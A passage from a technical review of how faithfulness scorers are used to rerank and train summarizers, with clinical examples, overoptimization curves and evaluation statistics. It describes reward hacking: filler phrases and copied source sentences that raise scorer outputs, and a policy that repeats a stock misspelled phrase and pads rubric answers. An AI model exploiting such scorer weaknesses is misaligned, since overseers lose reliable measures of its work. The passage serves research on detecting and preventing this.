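2. An extraction model lists the clinical terms in the findings, following a scheme called RadGraph. Each term is a body part or an observation, and observations are present, absent or uncertain. The list also records whether the term relates to another one.
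3. A second BART model, trained on past reports, turns this list into the list it expects for the radiologist's summary.
4. The reranker returns the candidate whose own list best matches the predicted one.

If $T_C$ is the candidate's list and $T'$ the predicted one, the match is:

$$\text{score}=\frac{2\,|T_C\cap T'|}{|T_C|+|T'|}$$

"Effusion, absent" and "effusion, present" are different entries, so a reversed finding lowers the score. On MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-ray reports, the chosen summaries had these RadGraph scores against the real references:

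| Candidates ranked by | RadGraph score |
|---|---|
| Overlap with the findings | 38.2 |
| Beam search order | 44.3 |
| Overlap with the predicted facts | 53.2 |
| Overlap with the real reference (upper limit) | 60.1 |

Xie and colleagues think the first row reflects how much the facts in the findings differ from those in the summary. The row isn't evidence that checking the source makes summaries less faithful. Their overlap formula includes recall, so it penalizes a good summary for leaving out most of the findings.

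Part of the nine-point gain over beam search may also come from matching the radiologists' phrasing. In one example, the reference was "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process." Beam search chose "Unremarkable chest radiographic examination", which scored zero. FactReranker chose the reference's exact wording and scored 100, although many readers would take much the same message from either sentence. Xie and colleagues report only automatic scores, so the study doesn't show whether a doctor would find the chosen summaries more faithful.

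### Agreement with the reference or support from the source

Both methods aim for agreement with a reference summary, and that can differ from faithfulness:

| A fact in the generated summary is | Faithful? | Effect on agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| in the source and the reference | yes | raises it |
| only in the source | yes | lowers it |
| only in the reference | no | raises it |
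| in neither | no | lowers it |

The third case has the same problem as XSum. A radiologist has seen the X-ray and may mention something in the impression that isn't in the findings. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a study of 200 hospital admissions, warns that a physician's summary may include information the model never received and omit useful facts the model did receive.

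Researchers still have practical reasons to use references. Zhang and colleagues found CheXpert less accurate on the findings section, where radiologists write in a different style. A reference also shows which of the many findings matter. When a model writes the whole report from an X-ray image, there is no source text to check against. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) still rewards agreement with the reference report on clinical observations and RadGraph entries. *REVA-PO* (2026) warns that a RadGraph reward can favor an incoherent string of common medical terms over a more useful report.

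### Testing scorers before training on them

In *Aligning Factual Consistency for Clinical Studies Summarization through Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Cohan and Gerstein (2023) measured how well general scorers agreed with human ratings, then used the best ones as rewards. Their summarizers wrote the conclusion of a clinical trial from the rest of its abstract, or the conclusion of a review from the abstracts of about ten trials.

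People rated factual consistency on a ten-point scale. The model chosen for reinforcement learning, ConFiT, averaged 6.3 on both tasks beforehand:

| Scorer | Trials: correlation with ratings | Trials: rating after training | Reviews: correlation with ratings | Reviews: rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.57 | 7.3 | 0.21 | 6.3 |
| QAFactEval | 0.55 | 7.3 | 0.31 | 7.3 |
| QuestEval | 0.53 | 7.1 | 0.38 | 7.0 |
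| FactCC | 0.37 | not used | 0.17 | not used |
| SummaC | 0.36 | not used | 0.30 | not used |
| ROUGE | 0.27 | not used | 0.08 | not used |

On trial conclusions, the entailment scorers FactCC and SummaC matched human judgments much less closely than the question-answering scorers did. On reviews, DAE matched human judgments poorly, and using it as a reward brought no improvement. This supports checking scorers against human judgments before using them as rewards, but with only three rewards, the pattern could be a coincidence.

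The gains are also hard to explain. Training on QAFactEval raised the trial summaries' QAFactEval score only from 3.835 to 3.849, while the scores of the four original summarizers ranged from 3.64 to 4.41. Yet people rated the summaries a full point higher, whereas in most other studies the reward rises far more than the human ratings. Tang and colleagues question whether such slight increases in the score mean that the model has become more factual. Each human rating averaged the scores of two crowdworkers and one medical student, so the ratings mostly reflect non-expert judgment.

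One of their examples suggests another explanation. Before reinforcement learning, a summary of trials of the anti-vomiting drug ondansetron attached a *p*-value to the wrong result. Afterwards, the summary said only that the drug was effective and well tolerated. Dropping all the numbers removed the error but also the size of the effect.

Correlation with human ratings within a test set also doesn't guarantee that a scorer will score a new kind of summarizer fairly. Human raters found GPT-3's summaries the most consistent of the four systems, but on trial conclusions, the three scorers that were later used as rewards all ranked GPT-3 last.

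### Shortening health questions

Patients often bury a medical question in a long message. Yadav, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Abstractive Question Summarization with Question-aware Semantic Rewards*, trained a summarizer to extract it. One reward compared the generated question's type, such as dosage or treatment, with that of the reference question, and the other compared their focus, usually a drug or a disease. The classifiers for these rewards reached F1 scores of 97% for type and 77% for focus, so the focus reward was noisier.

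Two experts in medical informatics judged 50 summaries from each of two datasets. On MeQSum, a set of consumer health questions, using both rewards reduced the average number of incorrect summaries from 23 to 11 and raised the average number of perfect ones from 8.5 to 26.5. On MATINF, which was translated from Chinese, incorrect summaries fell only from 10.5 to 10. The MeQSum gain is large, but the experts judged factual consistency by whether a summary included the key medical terms, which does not directly test whether it added unsupported information.

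A patient hoping for a discount asked who makes the drug bromocriptine and mentioned that ten pills cost $78. The model with ordinary training summarized this as "what is bromocriptine?", which omits the question about the manufacturer. The model trained with rewards included that question but added "and how much does it cost?" Yadav and colleagues call this second summary perfect, although the patient already knew the price and hadn't asked about it.

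### Checking against the patient's record

Large language models make it easier to check clinical text against its source. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO to write medical notes from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o splits the conversation and each note into short claims. The reward is the F1 of precision (the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports) and recall (the share of the conversation's claims that the note covers). This requires no human-written note, which removes the reference problem.

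On test conversations, precision rose from 84% to 90% and recall from 65% to 69%. On a second dataset not used in training, precision rose from 89% to 91% and recall from 65% to 70%. These same measures supplied the reward. No clinicians judged the notes, but as a separate check, GPT-5 compared notes from before and after training. It found fewer hallucinations and omissions in the new notes and preferred them for completeness and brevity. According to the abstract, it also preferred them for factuality, but the results section describes the two versions as almost equal on that point.

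Clinicians can contribute without reading every output. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Haredasht, Shah and colleagues (2025) have clinicians list the key facts for a patient, then let several language models vote on whether a summary includes each one. They validated the method using majority votes from seven physicians. It is an evaluation tool. As a reward, it would measure whether summaries include the key facts but would not detect invented additions.

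The strongest recent evidence comes from *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, because clinicians counted the hallucinations without knowing which model had written each text. The detector, MedCAT, links medical terms in the hospital notes and the discharge instructions to a standard vocabulary and flags terms that the notes don't support. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

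| Version | All hallucinations | Contradictions | Consistency rating | Relevance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29 | 8 | 4.08 | 3.23 |
| Trained on clinicians' own instructions | 57 | 7 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Drafts revised using MedCAT | 25 | 1 | 4.08 | 4.13 |
| Preference training on the revisions | 15 | 8 | 4.40 | 3.90 |

Training on the clinicians' instructions nearly doubled the hallucinations, probably because doctors include things they know about a patient that aren't in the notes given to the model. Preference training roughly halved them, and relevance improved, so the model didn't just leave out important information. The counts are small and not adjusted for length, and hallucinations fell less for Gemma 3 4B, from 15 to 13.

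For Llama 3.1 8B, preference training reduced only unsupported content, from 21 cases to seven. Contradictions, which would include writing "effusion" for "no effusion", stayed at eight. Revising drafts with the same detector left only one contradiction, so the detector's feedback may help correct such errors in a finished draft.

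## Which scorer weaknesses can a summarizer exploit?

A summarizer can exploit a scorer's error when some feature it can repeat across summaries, perhaps a stock phrase or a copied sentence, raises the score whether or not the summary is faithful. Once a system selects or trains for high scores, these errors do much more damage than random ones, which aren't tied to any repeatable feature.

### Why exploitable errors grow

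Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case of random error. The measured score *s* is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both follow a normal distribution. The average true quality of outputs with the score *s* is then:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

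If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of every measured gain is real. Higher scores still mean better outputs, so this kind of error wastes effort but never makes further optimization harmful. (Noise with rare but enormous errors can break the rule.)

If 1% of a summarizer's outputs contain a phrase that the scorer always ranks first, a system that returns the best of 16 independent samples will return such an output 15% of the time, and with 64 samples 47% of the time. Training with the score as a reward can spread the phrase to nearly every summary, because each rewarded sample makes it more probable in the next round. Random scoring errors, by contrast, mostly cancel out over many updates.

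Exploitable errors are also hard to see in advance. Ordinary summaries that reuse more of the source's words tend to be more faithful, so a scorer that relies on word overlap can do well on a benchmark. A summarizer trained to maximize that score can reuse far more of the source's words than any summary in the benchmark, until more copying no longer means more faithfulness.

### What moves a score besides the facts

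In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024, revised 2025), Ramprasad and Wallace tested six scorers for this kind of weakness. They first trained a small neural network to predict human faithfulness labels from six surface features, including the overlap of word pairs, the share of names that occur in the source and the share of new words. On datasets outside its training data, the network did about as well as UniEval (which treats evaluation as yes-or-no questions), QuestEval and the trained version of SummaC, and it did better than all three on dialogue summaries. AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4 with a rating prompt still outperformed it.

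Ramprasad and Wallace point out that the scorers don't necessarily use these features. But a scorer that did could still score well on the benchmarks. The revised study therefore uses surface features to sort test cases into easy, medium and hard. Candidate C for the Harwick notice would probably be an easy case, since its £200,000 appears nowhere in the source. Candidate B would be harder because "town hall" does appear there. Harder cases matter more for training because those errors are likely to remain after a policy stops making the easy ones.

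The next test used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with the smallest possible edits. A good scorer should rate the corrected version clearly higher. A GPT-4 model also rewrote the unfaithful summaries without changing the facts, by paraphrasing, shuffling sentences, substituting synonyms, rephrasing with a negation or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. These rewrites kept the original error, so their scores should barely change.

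Finally, they tried text with no content at all. They searched the top-scoring fifth of summaries for typical word pairs and chose the fragment "the document discusses". A second phrase simply asserted that the summary was consistent with the document. They scored both phrases alone and at the end of existing summaries. The average changes were:

| Scorer | Error corrected | Irrelevant source sentence added | Phrase in place of the summary | Phrase added to the summary |
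|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | no change | large rise | not gameable | not gameable |
| SummaC (trained) | little or no rise | large rise | over +0.2 | +0.10 to +0.15 |
| UniEval | small rise | about the same as a correction | over +0.2 | +0.10 to +0.15 |
| AlignScore | large rise | about the same as a correction | over +0.2 | +0.10 to +0.15 |
| MiniCheck | large rise | less than a correction | over +0.2 | +0.10 to +0.15 |
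| GPT-4 as judge | large rise | less than a correction | not gameable | not gameable |

An incomplete sentence scored higher than real summaries on four of the six scorers. Adding a phrase raised scores about as much as correcting an error, and often more than replacing summaries from small models, such as Llama 7B, with summaries from GPT-4 or Gemini.

A few examples from the study help explain the rise. Ramprasad and Wallace picked them because they are striking, so the gains are larger than average. The last column is a calculation from the first two:

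| Scorer | Original sentence | Phrase alone | Both together | Mean of the two separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (trained) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is the mean of the sentence scores, so the filler dilutes the bad sentence's low score, as any high-scoring sentence would. Using the minimum instead would prevent this, though Laban and colleagues found it less accurate overall. For SummaC and AlignScore, the combined score is well above the mean, so dilution can't be the whole explanation.

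Adding an irrelevant source sentence probably works by dilution too, and a summarizer is much more likely to learn to do this, since most summarizers already copy from the source. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia compared five scorers on 11 datasets and found them biased against outputs that paraphrase heavily or draw on distant parts of the source. Training a summarizer on such a scorer would therefore tend to reward copying one sentence over combining two.

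A summarizer might also exploit a bias against negation. All six scorers in Ramprasad and Wallace's study gave lower scores when text was rephrased with "not", even though its meaning stayed the same. In radiology, using a scorer with this bias as the reward might teach a summarizer to leave out findings such as "no effusion".

All of this evidence is about scorers, not trained summarizers. Ramprasad and Wallace edited the texts themselves, which doesn't show that a trained model has learned to exploit the same weaknesses. A summarizer that never writes "the document discusses" is never rewarded for the phrase, so it can't learn to use it from the reward. To show that training exploited a weakness, researchers would have to count how often the feature occurs before and after training and check whether human readers see a matching gain in faithfulness.

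### Why the LLM judge failed differently

GPT-4 resisted the filler phrases, probably for two reasons. It rates the summary as a whole, so an extra sentence doesn't automatically raise an average. It also follows an instruction, whereas trained scorers like AlignScore and MiniCheck may have learned from their examples which wording tends to go with a high score. Resisting filler doesn't by itself make a scorer good, since QuestEval also resisted it but its scores didn't respond to corrections.

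The judge's weakness is its prior knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT models on sources whose facts had been altered to contradict what language models have learned, and found that the models often relied on prior knowledge instead of the altered source. If an altered article puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, a faithful summary must do the same, but a judge relying on prior knowledge may score it as unfaithful.

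The test may understate the problem, because a summary that puts the tower in Paris directly contradicts the altered article. More often, a summary adds a true fact that the source doesn't mention, like Mr Juncker's title, and nothing in the source contradicts it. Roit and colleagues' scorer probably passed many additions for this reason. If the policy and the judge learned from similar data, the policy can add many such facts without losing any reward.

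### When training finds the weakness

Stiennon and colleagues found that a policy can exploit its scorer. They trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty strength, and had labelers compare the outputs with reference summaries. The reward model predicted overall preference, not faithfulness, but a policy can exploit any imperfect scorer.

Lightly optimizing against the reward model produced better summaries. With further optimization, people liked the summaries less even as the reward model predicted they would improve, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences.

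An over-optimized policy reused the same wording in summaries of unrelated posts. It summarized a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about taking up gymnastics and finding a job also contained the misspelled phrase "stubbornly postponees". Each summary kept the rough gist of its post, so a check of the main topic might not have caught the problem.

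They also tested reward models on edited texts, much as Ramprasad and Wallace did later. In one test, they added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher 66% of the time. The formula above came from a policy trained against a model of that size, so its pleas for help may exploit the same weakness. But no one would have expected "stubbornly postponees" from these edits, so training can reveal weaknesses that a researcher wouldn't think to test for.

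### The shape of the curve

Tracing such curves precisely takes a lot of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of responses, then optimized a language model against the proxies and tracked the gold score. The tasks were general instructions, not just summaries.

They measured how far the optimized model had moved from the original as $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed different curves for best-of-*N* selection and reinforcement learning:

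$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The α and β here are not the ones that set KL penalties in earlier formulas. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term, which eventually lowers the gold score, mostly to exploitable errors. Random error makes α smaller than the rate at which the proxy score rises. For best-of-*N*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. They fitted this curve on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

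The distance for best-of-*N* has a simple formula. Let *u* be the share of the model's outputs that score lower than a given one. For a random output, every value of *u* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of *N* independent samples, the density of *u* is $Nu^{N-1}$, and averaging its logarithm gives:

$$\text{KL}=\ln N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 1.84 for 16 samples and 3.17 for 64. The table adds the gold scores that the curve would give for two imaginary scorers, both with α = 1:

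| Samples | KL | *d* | Gold score if β = 0.3 | Gold score if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

Going from 16 to 64 samples still helps a little with the first scorer but does harm with the second. The distance from the original model is the same for both, because its formula depends only on the number of samples. By that formula, best-of-*N* moves away from the original model slowly, since quadrupling the samples adds only 1.34 to the distance. But we can't tell from the formula whether a faithfulness scorer is past its peak. That depends on α and β, and measuring them takes human ratings at several values of *N*.

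The formula also assumes that samples are independent, but candidates from one beam are not. It assumes no ties as well, but a scorer that returns only "faithful" or "hallucinated" produces many, so it moves the output less. If 48% of candidates pass such a scorer, as in the earlier reranking example, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln(1/0.48), or 0.73, however many samples the system draws.

KL distances also aren't comparable between optimization methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*N* for the same change in gold score. The two methods looked more similar when compared at equal proxy scores. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that the two methods produced about equally good summaries at the same average reward.

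### Defenses during training

A KL penalty is the most common defense. It keeps the policy from collapsing into a single way of writing and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. But in their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance from the original model, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

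If it holds generally, a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves along the curve but doesn't raise the curve. Finding the right strength then requires human ratings, because the scorer's ratings keep rising past the peak. A penalty can also be too heavy. People accepted far more summaries with Roit and colleagues' lighter penalty than with their heavier one, so the heavier one stopped the policy well before its peak.

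DPO can also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The curve fits well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

The same study tested a correction for length, the most familiar exploitable feature. The correction changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but over-optimization persisted and may have worsened. Correcting for length seems to stop a summarizer from exploiting length but not other features. Smaller models relied more on length, which fits the length collapse that Roit and colleagues saw in their smallest policy.

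Ramprasad and Wallace recommend that scorers also consider whether a summary covers the main content. This would stop the phrase "the document discusses" from earning a high score by itself, but a policy could still add the phrase to a summary that already covers everything. Preventing this calls for a length penalty or a score based on the worst sentence. Coverage terms can also be exploited, as candidate F showed, unless any unsupported claim cancels the credit for coverage.

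Better scorers help more directly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β shrank steadily as the proxy model grew, and more training data also raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. For a faithfulness scorer, this suggests spending money on new human labels before training longer.

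A larger scorer can still have weaknesses that a smaller one lacks. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred the pointless "What should I do?" only about 26% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller model. But given a post's title and the same title written twice, the larger model chose the single title only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller one. The larger model also undervalued human edits that improved a summary by shortening it. It preferred the edited version 66% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. When the improvements made the summary longer, the model and people agreed almost exactly.

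Larger, newer models are not always better scorers. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested language models on whether articles supported their summaries, using a multilingual set of human judgments. An older model trained specifically for this dataset reached a correlation of 0.59 with the human answers, while none of the language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 0.50. Those two agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the human annotators, so they probably share many mistakes. This limits how much an ensemble of such judges could add.

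The last defense is to have people judge the policy's new outputs and retrain the scorer on those judgments, so that it can learn to penalize any tricks the policy has found. Stiennon and colleagues did this repeatedly. The training data for their final reward models included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained against the previous reward model. They also changed other parts of the process, so the benefit of these comparisons alone is unclear.

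Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If a policy covers the distance *d* in *k* equal steps, with a retrained reward model for each, the gold score becomes:

$$R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and *d* = 4, one round gives 1.78 and four rounds give 4.00. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, which was not tested experimentally. Retraining reduces only the exploitable part of the error, since α already includes the loss from random noise. It also needs new human labels in every round, which a project that uses SummaC or AlignScore off the shelf doesn't collect.

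## What counts as an independent check of the gains?

Selecting or training for a high score is bound to raise that score, so evidence of real improvement has to come from somewhere else. Four common checks differ in how many errors they can share with the scorer that a system optimized:

| Check | What it can share with the optimized scorer |
|---|---|
| The same scorer | every error |
| A related scorer held out for evaluation | training data, method, and biases such as favoring copied text |
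| A language-model judge from another family | much of the text it learned from, including facts about the world |
| Human readers who see the source | fewer errors, though people also trust confident writing |

A held-out scorer exposes only the errors it doesn't share with the scorer being optimized. Suppose reranking raises the optimized score by 0.20, with 0.05 coming from better-supported summaries, 0.10 from a bias toward copying, and 0.05 from a quirk of that scorer. A held-out scorer with the same bias toward copying would show a gain of 0.15, three times the real one. SummaC and AlignScore could easily share a bias like this, since irrelevant source sentences raised both scores in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests.

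A judge from another model family has a different developer but has read much of the same web. In Gehrmann's test, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89% of summaries, the language models matched human labels roughly 72% of the time. At that accuracy, two judges with independent errors would agree on only 60% of summaries. Agreement of 89% implies that when one judge is wrong, the other is wrong too about four times in five. (Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels.)

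Training can exploit such overlap. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, describes a policy trained against judges that reason before answering. The policy's outputs also fooled the separate "gold" judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

### What translation raters found

The clearest comparison of automatic and human checks comes from machine translation. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each source text. Some of their systems chose one translation by MBR decoding, and others used a scorer that compares each translation with its source, much as an entailment reranker does with summaries.

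MetricX-QE is a scorer of the second kind. Averaged over 14 language pairs, its choices compared with greedy search as follows:

| Evaluated by | Relation to MetricX-QE | Greedy search | Chosen by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | the same scorer | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | same family | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | another neural family | 82.3 | 84.4 |
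| CometKiwi23-XXL (higher is better) | another neural family | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET22 (higher is better) | another neural family | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| chrF (higher is better) | overlap of letter sequences | 57.2 | 49.3 |

Human raters judged these translations worse than those from greedy search, although a researcher who had held out MetricX, XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL would have counted gains on all three as confirmation. The raters marked and weighted the errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. The same rater handled every translation of a segment, so differences in strictness between raters could not favor one system.

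None of the single scorers that Kovacs and colleagues tested this way generally beat greedy search in human ratings, but an ensemble did, by a statistically significant margin. The ensemble ranked the 128 candidates by each of several neural and word-overlap scorers, then chose the candidate with the best average rank.

One example shows why combining scorers can help. In a Chinese source text, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet but can ship in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation saying that the item was out of stock, so using one to check the other would not have revealed the mistake. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 gave this translation lower scores, and an ensemble that included them selected an accurate one.

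In earlier human evaluations, MBR decoding with a single scorer beat greedy search. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older systems produced clumsier sentences, which left more for a scorer to improve. When greedy output is already fluent, using a scorer that favors smooth wording can improve little and may select a less accurate text. This explanation is plausible, but their study used only one translation model and one rater per segment.

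The warning about related scorers should also apply to summaries, since current summarizers are fluent too. The ensemble's success is less certain to carry over. Omissions count as errors in a translation, which has to convey the whole source, but a summarizer can often raise every faithfulness score in an ensemble by saying less. The closest equivalent for summaries is Wan and colleagues' combination of four scorers, and its gain in human evaluation on XSum could be partly luck.

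### Which scores rise together

In September 2026, the group behind ConSUM measured how far an improvement in one score spreads to others. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, chose among 256 English-to-German translations per source with COMET, a neural scorer, as the utility. The scores have different scales, so the last column divides each gain by the largest possible one, which comes from always picking the candidate that the scorer in that row rates highest:

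| Evaluated by | Change from output without MBR | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (the utility) | +8.00 | 75% |
| COMETKiwi | +4.86 | 56% |
| BLEURT | +3.34 | 24% |
| BERTScore | +0.94 | 13% |
| chrF | +0.55 | 4% |
| BLEU | −0.50 | −3% |

COMETKiwi shares much of its design with COMET, so it is not an independent check, even though it compares translations with the source and needs no reference. It would confirm more than half of the possible gain, while BLEU, which counts overlapping words, shows a slight loss. The true gain could lie anywhere in between, because BLEU is a crude measure and the study had no human raters. The study's summarization tests on XSum showed the same tendency.

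To reduce this overfitting, they arrange the scores between candidates and pseudo-references in a table and keep only its one or two strongest patterns before averaging. With BLEURT as the utility, keeping one pattern lowered the BLEURT score by 1.0 point and raised the average of the other scores by 0.21 standard deviations. For summaries, this could filter out erratic scores but probably not a false detail that most samples share, such as a wrong price, because agreement about that detail is likely to be one of the strongest patterns.

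### A panel of judges

A panel of strong judges is a better check than one related scorer, but it has limits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should state. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a training judge marked as met.

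They compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served only as evaluators. The last column below covers criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and gives the share that all three evaluators rejected:

| Training judge and subject | Wrongly credited before training, share of all criteria | Wrongly credited during training, share of new credits |
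|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two columns have different denominators, and the second is the one that matters for training. By the end of the medical run, nearly two thirds of the credit the policy had newly gained was wrong, even though the judge wrongly credited only a tenth of all criteria.

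The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly identical. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the right claim. If better judges make the same kinds of mistakes less often, the three evaluators may share some of these mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also trained each configuration only once.

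The evaluators' verdict could reverse when they judged without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong training judge, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, so the model gained more by adding content than by avoiding errors. A reward for including key facts could have the same effect on summaries.

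A panel of judges also stops being an independent check once its scores are used as the reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes using an ensemble of judges as the reward, partly because a single judge's scores vary with response length, response order and the random seed. This may well produce a better reward, but other judges or people then need to do the evaluation.

### How human ratings mislead

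People who read the source provide the strongest check, if they are asked the right question. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group rated overall quality from one to five, and another marked ten kinds of error. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating.

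Refusing a reasonable request lowered overall ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the input lowered them much less, so people could prefer a model's output more often even as it became less faithful. This matters for studies like Choi and colleagues', in which students chose the better summary overall.

Asking directly about errors helps but doesn't remove the problem. Hosking and colleagues paired some outputs with the wrong input. Crowdworkers should have marked these as irrelevant but not as factually wrong, since facts about the world don't depend on the input. They still marked more factual errors in them, apparently because a poor general impression affected their other answers.

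In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models write more confidently or more cautiously. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error and found that crowdworkers missed many factual errors and misrepresentations, especially in confident text. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious text than in ordinary text, but the researchers found fewer. A training method could therefore get better faithfulness ratings by making summaries sound more confident without removing any errors, or worse ratings by teaching appropriate caution, even if it removed some errors.

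### Scales and agreement

A five-point scale adds uncertainty because one reader may give a summary with a wrong date four points and another two. Averages can also start near the top, as in ConSUM's study, where summaries already scored 4.79 without reranking. Roit and colleagues' yes-or-no question fits the definition of faithfulness better, but it can't show an improvement from three errors to one. If readers mark each unsupported passage, researchers can calculate the share of fully faithful summaries and the number of errors.

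Agreement figures need care when errors are rare. Suppose two readers each call five of 100 summaries unfaithful, but never the same five. They agree on 90 summaries, all of which both consider faithful. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for chance agreement, but they estimate chance differently:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.905}{1-0.905}=-0.05\qquad\qquad \text{AC1}=\frac{0.90-0.095}{1-0.095}=0.89$$

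The second reader confirmed none of the first reader's errors, yet their AC1 agreement score was 0.89, which looks excellent. Hosking and colleagues reported AC1 values of 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. They attribute the gap to refusals being easier to spot, but the rarity of refusals could also have contributed. Studies of faithfulness should report how often a second reader confirms the first reader's errors.

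### How many documents a study needs

When the same documents appear in both conditions, researchers can subtract one rating from the other for each document. If these differences have a standard deviation σ, the 95% margin of error for their mean over *n* documents is:

$$\text{margin}=\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

With σ = 0.5 and 50 documents, the margin of error is ±0.14 points. ConSUM's human study used 50 articles and found a gain of 0.08 points, which is within that margin if its ratings varied by a similar amount.

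To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain δ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs approximately:

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

For δ = 0.08 and σ = 0.5, the study needs about 307 documents. With only 50, the chance of detecting the gain is about 20%, and a statistically significant gain would be an overestimate, because it would have to exceed 0.14 points, nearly twice the true value. The number of documents needed depends heavily on σ, which researchers can estimate from a small pilot study. If σ is 1.0, the study needs four times as many, about 1,230.

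For a fixed number of ratings, adding documents improves precision more than adding readers per document. Suppose the true difference between two systems has a variance of 0.15 across documents, and the noise in one reader's ratings adds 0.30. If three readers rate each of 100 documents, the margin of error is ±0.10 points. If one reader rates each of 300 documents, the number of ratings is the same but the margin falls to ±0.08.

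### An evaluation design

A study of a new reranker or training method for news summaries could work as follows:

1. **Fix the choices in advance.** Researchers choose the scorer, its weight and the training checkpoint on development articles. They also write down the smallest gain in faithfulness that would matter and the largest loss of coverage they would accept.
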